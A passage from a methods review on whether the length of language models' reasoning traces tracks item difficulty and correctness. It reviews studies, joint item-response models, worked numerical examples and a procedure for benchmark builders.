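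Hu and Wang also computed Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if two settings differ with how probable they are if the settings do not. The three values were between 0.41 and 0.43, which favors no difference by a factor of about 2.4, short of the factor of 3 they require for moderate evidence. The published values look too high. The standard formula, with the reported t statistics, 12 pairs of observations and the stated prior, gives 0.29 to 0.30, which is just enough to count as moderate evidence for no difference. However, the 12 pairs are not independent, because they come from two related models on the same six tasks.

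Whichever values are right, they are weak evidence about the effect of effort, because the effort setting barely changed the trace lengths. On arithmetic, the average trace was practically as long at high effort as at low effort. On the tasks with longer traces, the setting had more effect, but still a small one compared with the differences between tasks. If the traces stay the same length, their correlation with human times has to stay the same too. Hu and Wang warn in their methods that an unchanged correlation is uninformative if the setting does not change the traces.

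They interpret the setting as an upper limit on reasoning and conclude that training determines how a model distributes tokens across items. An upper limit would explain the arithmetic result, because short traces never reach it. But that result would then not show what happens when effort does vary. A stronger test would use harder items and compare correlations only where high effort at least doubled trace length.

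In a more informative comparison from the same experiment, Hu and Wang contrasted easier and harder sums in four ways: addition against subtraction, no carrying against carrying, two numbers against three, and one digit against two. They made each contrast with sums in digits and in words, for both models at all three settings. The traces were longer for the harder sums in 47 of the 48 comparisons. The exception was one digit against two, in words, for the smaller model at high effort.

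The 48 comparisons amount to only about 16 independent ones, because the three effort settings produced nearly the same arithmetic traces. Some of the contrasts also make the question longer, and a model that copies the sum into its trace will write more when there are three numbers to copy. Carrying is a cleaner test, since 23 + 45 and 27 + 45 have the same number of digits. People took reliably longer over carrying when the sums were in digits (p = .007) but not when they were in words (p = .26). The larger model also wrote significantly more for carrying in digits at every setting, but the effect was not significant when both models were pooled (p ≈ .08). This is decent evidence that trace length can reflect difficulty and not just the length of the question, but it depends on one model.

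### Distilled models

Training affected the match far more than the effort setting did. Distillation means training a smaller model to reproduce the traces of a larger one. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared DeepSeek-R1 with distilled models. The average correlation between reasoning length and human response time was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.34 for the distilled models, a difference that is only just significant (p = .044).

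This result counts against the simplest version of the training-data explanation. If models wrote more on hard items only because they had imitated longer demonstrations, models trained by pure imitation should keep the pattern best, but these lost almost half of it. However, a smaller model may imitate inaccurately. As Davidson suggests, training the same base model with and without reinforcement learning would give a clearer answer.

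LaRT gives all test takers the same ω for an item. If distilled models write their longest traces on different items from other models, the equation treats that difference as random variation in length. The estimate of λ then goes up, and each ω becomes an average over groups with different patterns of trace length. Estimating ω separately for distilled and reinforcement-trained models would reveal this.

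### A known number of operations

When researchers know exactly how much work an item requires, they don't need human volunteers. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) used mazes on a 30 × 30 grid and A\*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path. A\* repeatedly examines the cell with the lowest sum of distance already traveled and estimated distance left. Its log has one entry for each operation, so the log's length directly measures how much searching the maze requires.

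The researchers trained a language model with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its A\* search log and solution. The model learned to write its own log, or trace, before giving a path. All the training mazes were generated with Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. The model found a valid path in 80% of 1,000 new mazes from the same generator, and its traces were visibly longer for mazes where A\* needed more operations.

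The relation disappeared on mazes from a generator that scatters walls at random and allows loops. The model solved 5 of 100 grids that had no obstacles between start and goal, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. Palod and colleagues conclude that length reflects how close a problem is to the training data rather than how much computation it requires.

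The evidence consists of scatter plots without correlation coefficients. Palod and colleagues judge the plots partly by how many points fall on the line where the model's trace is as long as the A\* log, which is too strict a standard for correlation. A model that always wrote exactly twice as much as A\* would have no points on that line, yet its trace lengths would rank the mazes in exactly the same order as the A\* logs. And since 95 of the 100 traces on open grids ended in failure, their lengths mostly show how this model fails and are weak evidence about how length responds to difficulty on problems a model can solve.

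Palod and colleagues knew the true difficulty of every maze and all of the model's training data, an advantage no study of a commercial model can match. They showed that a correlation between reasoning length and difficulty can be strong on familiar items but disappear on unfamiliar ones, and that a held-out test set from the same source won't reveal this.

Palod and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1 in their conclusions, but their own model was very different. It had no general training on text, was trained on only one kind of maze, and learned only by imitation, without reinforcement learning. A large reasoning model has been trained on such varied problems that few benchmark items will be as unfamiliar to it as an open grid was to the maze model. Davidson's posts were new to the models and had no correct answers, yet reasoning length still tracked difficulty. The maze result is a good reason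 to test large models on unfamiliar items, but we can't reliably predict from it how they will do.

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, also used problems with a known structure. Each problem is based on a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input. They looked for the reasoning length at which a model was most likely to be right. This length increased with the number of steps the machine had to take but did not depend on how many states it had. So a 3-state machine that takes 40 steps would call for more reasoning than a 30-state machine that takes 10.

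If that holds more widely, length indicates one kind of difficulty, the number of steps required. It may miss items that are hard because they require an unusual idea but then only a few lines of working. An operation count has a similar limitation, because it depends on the algorithm as well as the problem. The number of operations A\* needs to solve a maze is a poor guide to how much work another method would require.

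### Failure rates and the length of the question

Most people who use benchmarks consider an item harder if test takers fail it more often, and IRT difficulty refines the same idea. Failure rates are also easy to get because they are already in the data. However, they usually come from the same runs as the reasoning lengths. A token limit makes the longest runs fail, and right and wrong runs can differ in length even on the same item. Either would produce a correlation between length and failure that doesn't reflect the item's difficulty. Using failure rates from other models or from people avoids this problem. In Arthur's data, people answered 83% correctly on the items DeepSeek-R1 got right and 48% on those it got wrong, so human and model failures overlap a good deal.

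Question length complicates the comparison even with independent failure rates. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, gave 607 new competition-style mathematics problems to five models, five times each. They counted the words in each problem and in its author's solution, but did not analyze the models' traces. The failure rate had a rank correlation of 0.28 with problem length and 0.32 with solution length. In their regression, doubling a problem's length was associated with a failure rate about 8 percentage points higher. Problems that two strong models could solve had been revised or rejected, which narrows the range of difficulty and may have weakened these correlations.

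Longer questions fail more often, and they may also lead to longer traces, because a model has more to restate and more conditions to check. Some of the correlation between trace length and failure will then come from the question. The partial correlation removes that part:

$$r_{LF\cdot Q}=\frac{r_{LF}-r_{LQ}\,r_{FQ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{LQ}^2)(1-r_{FQ}^2)}}$$

Suppose the log length of the trace has a correlation of 0.40 with the failure rate and 0.50 with the log length of the question, and the log length of the question has a correlation of 0.28 with the failure rate, as in Cabrera and colleagues' data. The partial correlation between trace length and failure, controlling for question length, is then 0.31. In a joint model, the researcher can do much the same by regressing ω on the log length of the question and comparing the residuals with the item's difficulty, −b/a.

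Controlling for a problem's length can remove real differences in difficulty along with the nuisance variation. A problem may need more words because it imposes more conditions, and those conditions may be what makes it hard. Cabrera and colleagues treat their results as descriptive for this sort of reason. The length of a written solution is even more ambiguous, since it depends on the author's style as well as the mathematics. It is therefore sensible to report both the raw and partial correlations.

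### A procedure for a new set of items

1. Choose the outside measure of difficulty before looking at the lengths, and choose it to fit the claim. Human times suit a claim about which cases people find demanding, provided that human accuracy shows they did not simply give up. Operation counts suit generated puzzles. Failure rates suit a benchmark, if they come from other test takers or at least from separate runs.

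2. Record the length of every question, using one tokenizer or a word count, and calculate the correlation with and without controlling for it. Where possible, include pairs of items that differ in difficulty but not in length, like the sums with and without carrying.

3. Run each item several times at the temperature the developer recommends, and average the log lengths. Arthur's correlations settled down after 8 to 19 runs, depending on the model. Treat runs that hit the token limit as censored.

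4. Use enough items. With 160, a partial correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.44. With 30, the size of AIME25, the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.60, which is compatible with no relation at all.

5. Analyze each model separately before pooling, and keep distilled models apart from the rest.

6. Repeat the whole comparison on unfamiliar items, such as problems written after the model's release or puzzles from a generator with different rules. A random held-out portion of the same benchmark won't do, because the maze model passed that test. If the correlation falls sharply on the new items, length is usable as a sign of difficulty only for questions like the old ones.

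## Comparing right and wrong answers to the same item

Response length and correctness can be related at three levels. Between models, those that solve more items may write more, which is the relation LaRT's ρ measures. Between items, a model may write more on the items it solves less often. Between runs, a model's successful and failed attempts at the same item may differ in length. The relation can have a different sign at each level, and an average over all the data mixes the three. For example, a model that writes more on harder items does not necessarily write more when it fails a given item.

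### An invented example

In the table below, two models attempt each of two items ten times. The strong model writes more than the weak one, and both write more on the hard item. Wrong attempts are 25% longer than right ones for each model on each item.

| | Right runs | Average tokens | Wrong runs | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, easy item | 9 | 4,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Strong model, hard item | 8 | 6,000 | 2 | 7,500 |
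| Weak model, easy item | 6 | 1,000 | 4 | 1,250 |
| Weak model, hard item | 2 | 2,000 | 8 | 2,500 |
| All runs pooled | 25 | 3,760 | 15 | 3,000 |

In the pooled data, wrong runs are 20% shorter than right ones because 17 of the 25 right runs come from the strong model, which produces longer outputs, and 12 of the 15 wrong runs come from the weak model, which produces shorter ones. The same problem occurs when runs from both models are compared on a single item. On the hard item, right runs average 5,200 tokens and wrong runs average 3,500.

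Pooling one model's runs across both items produces the opposite error. The strong model's wrong runs are then 35% longer than its right ones, and the weak model's are 67% longer, because more of the failures come from the hard item, which takes more tokens whether or not the answer is right. Only comparing runs by the same model on the same item gives the correct figure of 25%.

### Failures by people and by models

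Wang distinguishes difficulty registration from deliberation allocation. Registration is how sensitive an agent's time or length is to differences in difficulty, and allocation is how the agent distributes further work once it meets difficulty. De Varda's correlations with human times concern registration. To study allocation, Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same item, using data released by de Varda and colleagues that cover six reasoning models, with one run per model on each item.

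The comparison used three tasks. H-ARC has 400 colored-grid puzzles, with 4,091 human attempts. INTUIT has 144 items about physical and social situations, with 1,536 attempts. Cortes has 86 relational reasoning items, with 20,052 attempts. Wang left out arithmetic because the reasoning models solved every item.

For each group, Wang first calculated the difference in average log duration between wrong and right attempts, in standard deviations. Wang then estimated the same difference using a regression with a separate term for each item, so that an item's general difficulty could not produce it. The last two columns convert the regression results to percentages.

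| Task | Raw difference, people | Raw difference, models | Wrong attempts on the same item, people | Wrong attempts on the same item, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-ARC | −0.10 | 1.47 to 3.13 | 21% shorter | 31% longer |
| INTUIT | 0.07 | 0.59 to 1.42 | 10% shorter | 39% longer |
| Cortes | −0.31 | 0.82 to 1.96 | 34% shorter | 27% shorter |

The H-ARC range covers the four models with at least 298 scored answers. A fifth model, with 119 scored answers, also wrote more when it was wrong, and the sixth made too few errors for a comparison. The difference for humans on INTUIT was not significant (p = .087).

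In the human results on H-ARC, pooling the puzzles hides a relation between response time and correctness. People took longer on harder puzzles and failed them more often, but on any one puzzle the failed attempts were shorter. These two effects nearly cancel in the pooled figure. For the models, both effects make wrong traces longer. Wrong traces on H-ARC were 2.2 times as long as right ones overall, but only 1.3 times as long after controlling for the item. Right answers were also rare, and the 20 of 400 puzzles that QwQ-32B solved were presumably among the easiest for it.

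Some people worked on H-ARC puzzles for a long time and still got them wrong, so failure doesn't always mean that someone gave up. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid, and the slowest quarter had a median of 79. Controlling for the number of edits roughly halved the difference between successful and failed attempts.

The regressions also cannot show how repeated runs of one model differ, as Wang acknowledges. Each model ran only once per item, so the figures for models come from comparing different models on the same item. A term for each model adjusts for how much it writes in general, but rotation puzzles may be unusually hard for one model, which then writes more on them and gets more of them wrong. Wrong traces would then appear longer in the regression even if that model's right and wrong runs on any single puzzle were equally long.

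On Cortes, the conclusion depends on how one controls for difficulty. Wang's main estimate of the gap between people and models comes from a joint fit in which both share one term per item. On H-ARC, the gap is 0.66 log units in the joint fit (95% interval 0.50 to 0.81) and 0.51 when people and models are fitted separately, so it appears with both methods. On Cortes, it is 0.97 in the joint fit but only 0.11 between the separate fits. Human attempts supply about 13,500 of the 13,888 observations in the Cortes joint fit, so its item terms mostly reflect what people find hard. The separate fits therefore seem more reliable, and they show little difference between people and models on this task. However, each model made only five to eight errors on Cortes, too few to settle the question.

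### Repeated runs of one model

Comparing runs requires several answers to each question from the same model. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled such answers in *To Think or Not to Think*, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on MATH500 and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They measured how many standard deviations each answer's length was from the average for correct answers to the same question, and analyzed each model separately.

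On questions that a model solved in 25% to 75% of its attempts, accuracy was highest when answer length was near or slightly below the average for correct answers, and it fell as answers got shorter or longer than that. On easier questions, accuracy stayed high, with a slight drop for the longest answers. On harder questions, it stayed low at every length. He and colleagues conclude that length matters mainly for questions a model can solve only some of the time.

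A peak of this kind appears when wrong answers vary more in length than right ones. If p is the share of runs that are right, and f₁ and f₀ are the distributions of log length among right and wrong runs, the odds that a run of log length x is right are

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid x)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid x)}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

Suppose log lengths have a standard deviation of 0.4 among right runs and 0.7 among wrong ones, and the wrong runs average 0.2 higher, or about 22% longer. Accuracy then peaks about a quarter of a standard deviation below the average for right runs:

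| Share of runs that are right | Accuracy 2 SD below average length | Accuracy at the peak | Accuracy 2 SD above average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 65% | 25% |
| 95% | 93% | 97% | 87% |
| 5% | 3% | 9% | 2% |

All three rows use the same pair of length distributions. The curves for very easy and very hard questions may therefore be nearly flat because accuracy has little room to change, and length could be linked to correctness just as strongly on those questions as on the partly solvable ones. Comparing the length distributions of right and wrong runs would show whether this is so.

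These findings don't show that cutting a long run short would make its answer correct. He and colleagues also trained models with a reward for short answers, and accuracy improved on many questions that the original model had solved 25% to 50% of the time. But the training also rewarded correct answers, which could have raised accuracy by itself. Accuracy on questions chosen for their low scores also tends to be higher when measured again. In one such training run, the 4-billion-parameter model's answers became shorter at first and then longer again, mostly because its wrong answers got longer.

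*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), by Gong, Li and colleagues, studied theory-of-mind tasks, which are questions about what characters in a story believe about one another. On HiToM, the most complex of three benchmarks, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort setting to 69.3% at the highest. The setting made little difference on the other two. Stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and making it answer raised its HiToM score from 48.1% to 70.6%.

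These gains may come partly from a token limit. Gong and colleagues capped outputs at 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the setting. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, about the length of 2,048 tokens of English prose at four or five characters per token, so many of them could be unfinished runs. A higher effort setting would leave more runs unfinished, and forcing an answer at 1,500 tokens would turn some of them into correct answers. Repeating the experiment with a much higher cap would show how much of the effect remains.

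### The shortest sufficient trace

If models often write more than they need, the full length of a trace is a poor measure of how much reasoning an item requires. *Thinking Past the Answer* proposes defining an item's difficulty for a model as the length of the shortest opening portion of the model's trace that yields the correct answer.

To find that portion, the researchers split a finished trace into steps at its line breaks. They cut the trace after each step, add a fixed sentence that makes the model answer at once, and compare the answer with the key. They also test an empty trace. The difficulty is the number of steps before the first correct answer, so an item the model can answer without reasoning has a difficulty of zero. If no portion yields the correct answer, the difficulty is undefined, but in practice the researchers use the trace's full length.

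Everything after that point is what they call overthinking. It is verbose if the final answer is still right, and harmful if the final answer is wrong. The gap between the full and the sufficient length was large for both text-only models they tested:

| Model and benchmark | Steps in full trace | Steps to first correct answer | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, stopping at first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
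| Qwen3, GPQA | 125.5 | 28.9 | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME25 | 372.5 | 29.9 | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 177.1 | 30.9 | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME25 | 514.2 | 144.9 | 38.9% | 72.2% |

The last column is an upper bound that no user could reach, because finding the stopping point requires the answer key. Luck also raises this bound. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, offers four options, and a trace of 125 steps gives the model more than a hundred chances to name the right one. *Thinking Past the Answer* argues against luck as the explanation because harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones (24% against 11%), the reverse of what luck would produce. However, that comparison pools different questions. A stricter definition would require the answer to stay correct over several consecutive cuts.

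The AIME25 figures may be based on very few attempts. Accuracies of 58.3% and 91.7% can't come from one run on each of the 30 questions, and the smallest number of attempts that fits Qwen3's results is 12.

Stopping early without the answer key did not work. In tests on models that handle images, a rule that stopped reasoning once the answer had stayed the same for two steps reduced the average trace from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2% and the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 14.1%.

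The shortest sufficient trace depends on the model as well as the item. A model that has memorized a problem needs no steps, while another may need to derive the result. The trace's length also depends on how the model divides its text into lines, how well it answers when interrupted, and which run the researcher cut. Averaging over repeated runs would reduce some of this variation, but the result would still describe one model on one item. To estimate the item's difficulty independently of any one model, a benchmark builder would have to combine values from many models.

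A joint model should not replace reasoning length with this quantity, because the answer key determines where the sufficient portion ends and many of its values are zero.

### What longer wrong answers do to a joint model

Written as an equation, LaRT's assumption of conditional independence is

$$P(R,T\mid\theta,\tau)=P(R\mid\theta)\,P(T\mid\tau)$$

A model of this kind assumes that correctness and time are uncorrelated once ability and speed are held constant, as *Distinguishing Fast and Slow Processes in Accuracy* explains. Repeated runs of one AI model on one item hold both constant, so if the wrong runs still differ in length from the right ones, the assumption fails. *Conditional Dependence across Slow and Fast Item Responses* notes that recent studies of human testing often find such failures, and Bolsinova, Tijmstra and colleagues (2017) review their possible sources in *Conditional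 Dependence between Response Time and Accuracy*.

ρ describes only differences between models, so it cannot represent this dependence. When ρ is negative, longer traces raise the ability estimate even if they end in wrong answers. In the earlier example, a test taker had 14 right answers out of 30 and ρ was −0.8. If it wrote twice as many tokens on each of its 16 failures and changed nothing else, its ability estimate would rise by about 0.09, as much as it would for one more right answer.

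### A separate length distribution for wrong answers

Xu and colleagues suggest a mixture model to deal with long wrong answers but do not write it out. One version keeps LaRT's equation for correctness and replaces the single length equation with two:

$$\ln T_{ij}\mid R_{ij}=1\ \sim\ N(\omega_j-\varphi_j\tau_i,\ \lambda_{1j})$$

$$\ln T_{ij}\mid R_{ij}=0\ \sim\ N(\omega_j+\delta_j-\varphi_j\tau_i,\ \lambda_{0j})$$

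The new parameter δ is the extra log length of a wrong answer. In the invented data it is ln 1.25, or 0.22. With δ = 0 and equal variances, the model reduces to LaRT. The model needs separate variances because He and colleagues' peak in accuracy requires wrong answers to vary more in length than right ones. With equal variances, accuracy could only rise or fall steadily with length.

This version is no harder to fit. The data record which answers were wrong, so the algorithm subtracts δ from the log length of each wrong answer and uses the matching variance. Lengths are still lognormal given τ and the recorded answer, and LaRT's exact sampling still applies. But Xu and colleagues' proof of identifiability does not cover the new parameters.

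If all models typically double their length when they fail, δ is 0.69 and the test taker in the example no longer gains from doubling its length. A model that writes four times as much when it fails would still gain. Preventing that requires a separate δ for each model, which amounts to a third latent trait alongside ability and speed. Estimating this trait well would take repeated runs.

A single normal distribution may not fit the lengths of all wrong answers. Xu and colleagues suspect that some models fail to produce a valid trace on AIME25 and give short wrong answers. If other wrong answers are very long, the two groups have an average length that describes neither group. A mixture model that assigns each wrong answer to a short or a long group would fit better but needs more data.

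Runs cut off at the token limit can also make δ positive by themselves. Their censoring term should use the wrong-answer mean and variance.

### Testing whether the repair is necessary

With one run per model and item, a researcher can fit LaRT and compute two residuals for each response: the actual result minus the predicted probability of a right answer, and the actual log length minus the predicted log length. *A Psychometric Perspective on the Associations between Response Accuracy and Response Time* describes how researchers look for associations between such residuals in human tests. If LaRT's assumption holds, the correlation between the two residuals should be close to zero. A clear negative correlation means that unexpectedly long traces tend to end in wrong answers. This could also happen because some items are unusually hard for particular models, the same ambiguity as in Wang's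 data.

Repeated runs remove that ambiguity. For each model and item with both right and wrong runs, the researcher subtracts the average log length of the right runs from that of the wrong runs, then averages these differences across all such model-item pairs. If log lengths vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each pair has five right and five wrong runs, 40 pairs give a standard error of 0.05, which is small enough to detect a difference of 0.22 easily. Shuffling the right and wrong labels within each pair shows how large an average difference would arise by chance.

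A real difference may still be too small to affect the scores. The researcher should fit the joint model with and without δ and compare the two versions' ability estimates and predictions of unseen answers. If neither changes noticeably, LaRT's simpler equation is good enough for ranking models, even though it is inaccurate for their wrong answers.

### What "effort" can mean

The same token count can fit a model that tried harder, struggled or got stuck in a loop. Researchers often describe a longer trace as more effort, but this is an interpretation of the observed count.

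The text of the traces narrows the possible explanations a little. Wang compared right and wrong traces after controlling for length, item and model. On H-ARC, wrong traces contained 0.43 more hedges, such as "wait" or "hmm", per 1,000 characters, but were not clearly more repetitive. On Cortes, the rate of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher in wrong traces, and hedging did not differ significantly. Long failures thus look like hesitation on H-ARC and looping on Cortes. However, both descriptions are based only on wording, and a model may write "wait" out of a habit it acquired in training.

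DeepSeek-V3, which writes no separate reasoning trace, also produced longer outputs on the Cortes items it got wrong, so the pattern is not limited to reasoning models.

"Effort" might instead mean an amount of work set before the model starts generating. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* reports evidence that, before a model generates any reasoning tokens, its activations encode how many it will use, and that changing those activations changes the number. This could explain why harder items get longer traces, but not why two runs on the same prompt differ in length. The activations before the first token depend only on the prompt and are the same in both runs apart from rounding, so the differences in length must come from the random choice of tokens during generation.

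In Wang's economic explanation, an agent continues as long as the improvement it expects from another step outweighs the time and resources that step takes. People may stop early because they value their time or because further work looks hopeless. A model may continue because its training favored long responses, whether or not they were more accurate. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because they include durations and outcomes but no measure of what people or models expected.

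Wang proposes testing whether the extra tokens improve accuracy by randomly assigning token budgets to repeated runs of the same model on the same items, and making the model answer when the budget runs out. If accuracy keeps rising with the budget, longer reasoning helps on average, even though some long traces end in wrong answers. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, the additional tokens are wasted.

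## Adding step scores and answer probabilities

The limit on how much reasoning length can add to the ability estimate applies to any signal that, like length in LaRT, has its own latent trait. It does not apply to signals that depend directly on θ, such as right or wrong answers, step scores and pass rates (the share of repeated runs that end in the right answer). Step scores and pass rates could therefore add much more than length in principle, but the gain in practice depends on how much of what they record is new.

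### Marking each step

Xu and colleagues suggest step scores as an extension of LaRT. A grader, usually another language model, marks each step of a trace right or wrong, and every mark becomes a further binary response. They propose a probit link for the marks but have not fitted or tested such a model. The simplest version would be

$$P(S_{ijk}=1)=\Phi(a_{jk}\theta_i+b_{jk})$$

where S equals 1 if test taker i got step k of item j right.

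This equation assumes that step k is the same task for everyone. But the third step may set up an equation in one trace and check the answer in another, so a single a and b for "step 3" would mean little. Researchers would need a rubric of milestones that every solution has to reach, such as finding the radius and then the area. Without one, a model that splits its work into 200 short steps would also get far more marks than one that uses 20, so writing style would again affect the estimate.

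Even with a rubric, the marks from one trace are not independent. A wrong radius usually leads to a wrong area, whatever the model's ability. Suppose an item has four milestones, and a test taker of a given ability has an 80% chance overall of reaching each one. After the first milestone, the chance is 90% if the test taker reached the previous one and 40% if not.

| | Dependent steps | Independent steps |
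|---|---|---|
| All four right | 58% | 41% |
| All four wrong | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| Standard deviation of the number right | 1.15 | 0.80 |

The variance is 2.06 times what independence implies, so the four marks carry about as much information as 1.9 independent ones. Leaving the population distribution aside, on a test of 30 such items with a discrimination of 0.75 for every mark, treating the 120 marks as independent would give a standard error of 0.17, when the true value would be 0.25. The final answers alone would give 0.35, so the step marks help here, but counting them as independent roughly doubles the apparent precision.

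Psychometricians have the same problem when several questions are about one reading passage. A common solution is to add a random term for each combination of test taker and passage, which here would be a term for each trace. Another is to treat the number of milestones reached as a single graded response. A researcher could also keep the simple equation and correct only the standard errors, by treating all the marks on an item as one cluster. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* does this for several responses to the same item. If the final answer is already in the model, it is best to leave out the mark for the last step, because the two are nearly the same observation.

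### Labels for kinds of reasoning

A researcher can also label each step by what it does, regardless of whether it is right. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted steps into 17 categories, including restating earlier results (information organization), making a guess (hypothesis generation), recalling a similar problem (analogy recall) and checking for errors (self-monitoring). Their main data are 277,534 steps from DeepSeek-R1's traces on competition mathematics. People labeled 9,841 of the steps, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the rest with a prompt tuned to match the human labels. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.81 over all labels but averaged only 0.59 across categories because agreement on the rare ones was poor.

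Chen and colleagues then related each category's density, its share of the steps in a trace, to the difficulty levels of the MATH dataset and to trace length. As problems got harder and traces got longer, hypothesis generation and information organization became denser, while analogy recall became less dense. The paper gives only the direction of these relations, so we can't tell how strong they are or whether the labels predict difficulty better than length does. A partial correlation that controls for length would answer this.

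They also compared right and wrong traces. Information organization was denser in right traces by more than 4 percentage points, and hypotheses came on average 47% of the way through wrong traces and 35% of the way through right ones. But these comparisons pool problems of different difficulty. The harder AIME problems account for 121 of the 158 wrong traces that Gemini labeled and only 810 of the 1,773 right ones. The human labels cover 30 traces, which is too few to resolve this, and the interval for the difference between right and wrong traces includes zero for all four categories behind the main findings.

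An item response model could use the density of a label as its second outcome, where LaRT uses log length. It would then assume that the label means the same thing for every test taker. That seems doubtful, because the association between late hypotheses and wrong traces disappeared when Chen and colleagues analyzed a newer model, MiniMax-M2 (p > .9).

A label such as self-monitoring may not indicate ability. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ often check their work after reaching an answer, but DeepSeek-R1's checks corrected only five wrong answers, all by fixing the format. QwQ's checks corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Chen and colleagues then prompted the models to diagnose the causes of 62 uncorrected errors and change strategy, which fixed 43. They tested this prompt only on wrong answers, so the experiment cannot show how often it would make a right answer wrong.

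### Uncertainty while the model writes

Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Token entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v} p_t(v)\ln p_t(v)$$

Entropy is 0.69 if two tokens have a 50% chance each, and 0.06 if one has 99% and the other 1%. Averaging it over a trace gives a single number that could replace length in a joint model.

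Average entropy seems to overlap heavily with response length, both across models and under training. Huang, Lu and Zhang (2025), in *PEAR*, found that models with higher average entropy wrote longer responses on four mathematics benchmarks, though they plot the relation without giving a coefficient. When they trained three models with a reward that penalized entropy in the reasoning, responses became 38% to 59% shorter on average, compared with 8% to 12% under ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in the two models with the smallest and largest reductions in length.

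A second signal that overlaps with length adds little. Suppose the traits behind length and entropy each correlate at 0.6 with ability (θ), in absolute value. Length alone can add at most 0.56 to the precision of θ. If the two traits correlate at 0.8 with each other, using both raises that maximum only to 0.67. If they were uncorrelated, the maximum would be 2.57.

Uncertainty about the answer may be more useful than uncertainty about the next word. In *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, Guo (2025) studied solutions by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B to nearly 5,000 MATH problems. After each step, Guo used a separate model, Qwen3-8B, to measure entropy over the tokens of the known right answer, given the text so far. This entropy fell steadily in solutions that ended correctly. In wrong solutions, it stayed flat or rose for the harder subjects, while for the easier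 subjects it often fell but stayed higher than in right solutions.

Guo's measure requires the answer key and a second model, and it captures the second model's uncertainty rather than the tested model's. Wrong solutions also come from harder problems on average, so part of the contrast between right and wrong solutions may reflect differences in difficulty. The probability that Qwen3-8B assigned to the right answer did not consistently separate right solutions from wrong ones. This surprising result is a reason to test any measure of confidence before adding it to a psychometric model.

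### Judged and actual importance of steps

A correct step may not affect the outcome, so a researcher might ask the grader to weight steps by importance. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the text shows which steps matter.

Du and colleagues had three small Qwen3 models answer 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, ten times each, mostly with reasoning mode off. They stopped each response after every step and had the model continue from that point 50 times. The share of continuations that reach the original final answer measures how settled the answer is at that point. They call a step consequential if it very probably changed this share by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry trace, two steps begin by raising the possibility of a mistake. One changed nothing, while the other identified a sign error in a coordinate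 and raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

Only 1.8% of the smallest model's steps in the main test set were consequential. Four Qwen models of the same size or larger rated the importance of every step from the text alone, both before and after fine-tuning on the measured values. Their ratings were scored by PR-AUC, which is roughly the share of consequential steps among those ranked highest, averaged over cutoffs down the ranking. Random guessing would score about 0.02, and even a perfect judge would score well below 1 because measurements from 50 continuations are noisy.

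| Fine-tuned judges | Score | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a wrong final answer | 0.28–0.30 | About 0.6 |
| Responses with a right final answer | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

Without fine-tuning, even the best judge scored about a ninth of the ceiling. Du and colleagues point out that the better result on wrong responses may be partly an artifact, because wrong answers often appear suddenly in the step that states the final answer, and a judge can recognize that step by its wording.

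This is good evidence against weighting steps by a judge's opinion of their importance, at least for small models on mathematics. Du and colleagues did not test how well graders mark correctness. An inconsequential step can also still be necessary. If the model would write a certain calculation in every continuation, the step that contains it changes nothing, even though the solution depends on it.

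In the same experiment, 61% of the smallest model's responses with reasoning mode on were more likely than not to end correctly at every point from the first step onwards, compared with 24% with it off. Later step marks in such responses will mostly confirm that a correct answer was likely from the start, so they add little new information.

Measuring importance directly takes a lot of compute. A response of 100 steps requires 5,000 continuations, which use about as much compute as 2,500 complete attempts if the average continuation starts halfway through. That many complete attempts would give a very precise pass rate.

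### Modeling pass rates with Beta-IRT

A pass rate requires only final answers. Ordinary IRT expects a 0 or a 1, so Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, developed Beta-IRT for responses between the two:

$$P_{ij}\sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(\kappa\mu_{ij},\ \kappa(1-\mu_{ij})\big)$$

P is the observed pass rate, or the probability that a model assigns to the right option of a multiple-choice item. Its expected value μ follows the usual two-parameter curve, so ability and difficulty keep their usual meaning. The variance of P is μ(1 − μ)/(1 + κ), so P stays close to the curve when κ is large. An earlier model for continuous responses, *$\beta^3$-IRT* (2019), uses a different curve for the expected value.

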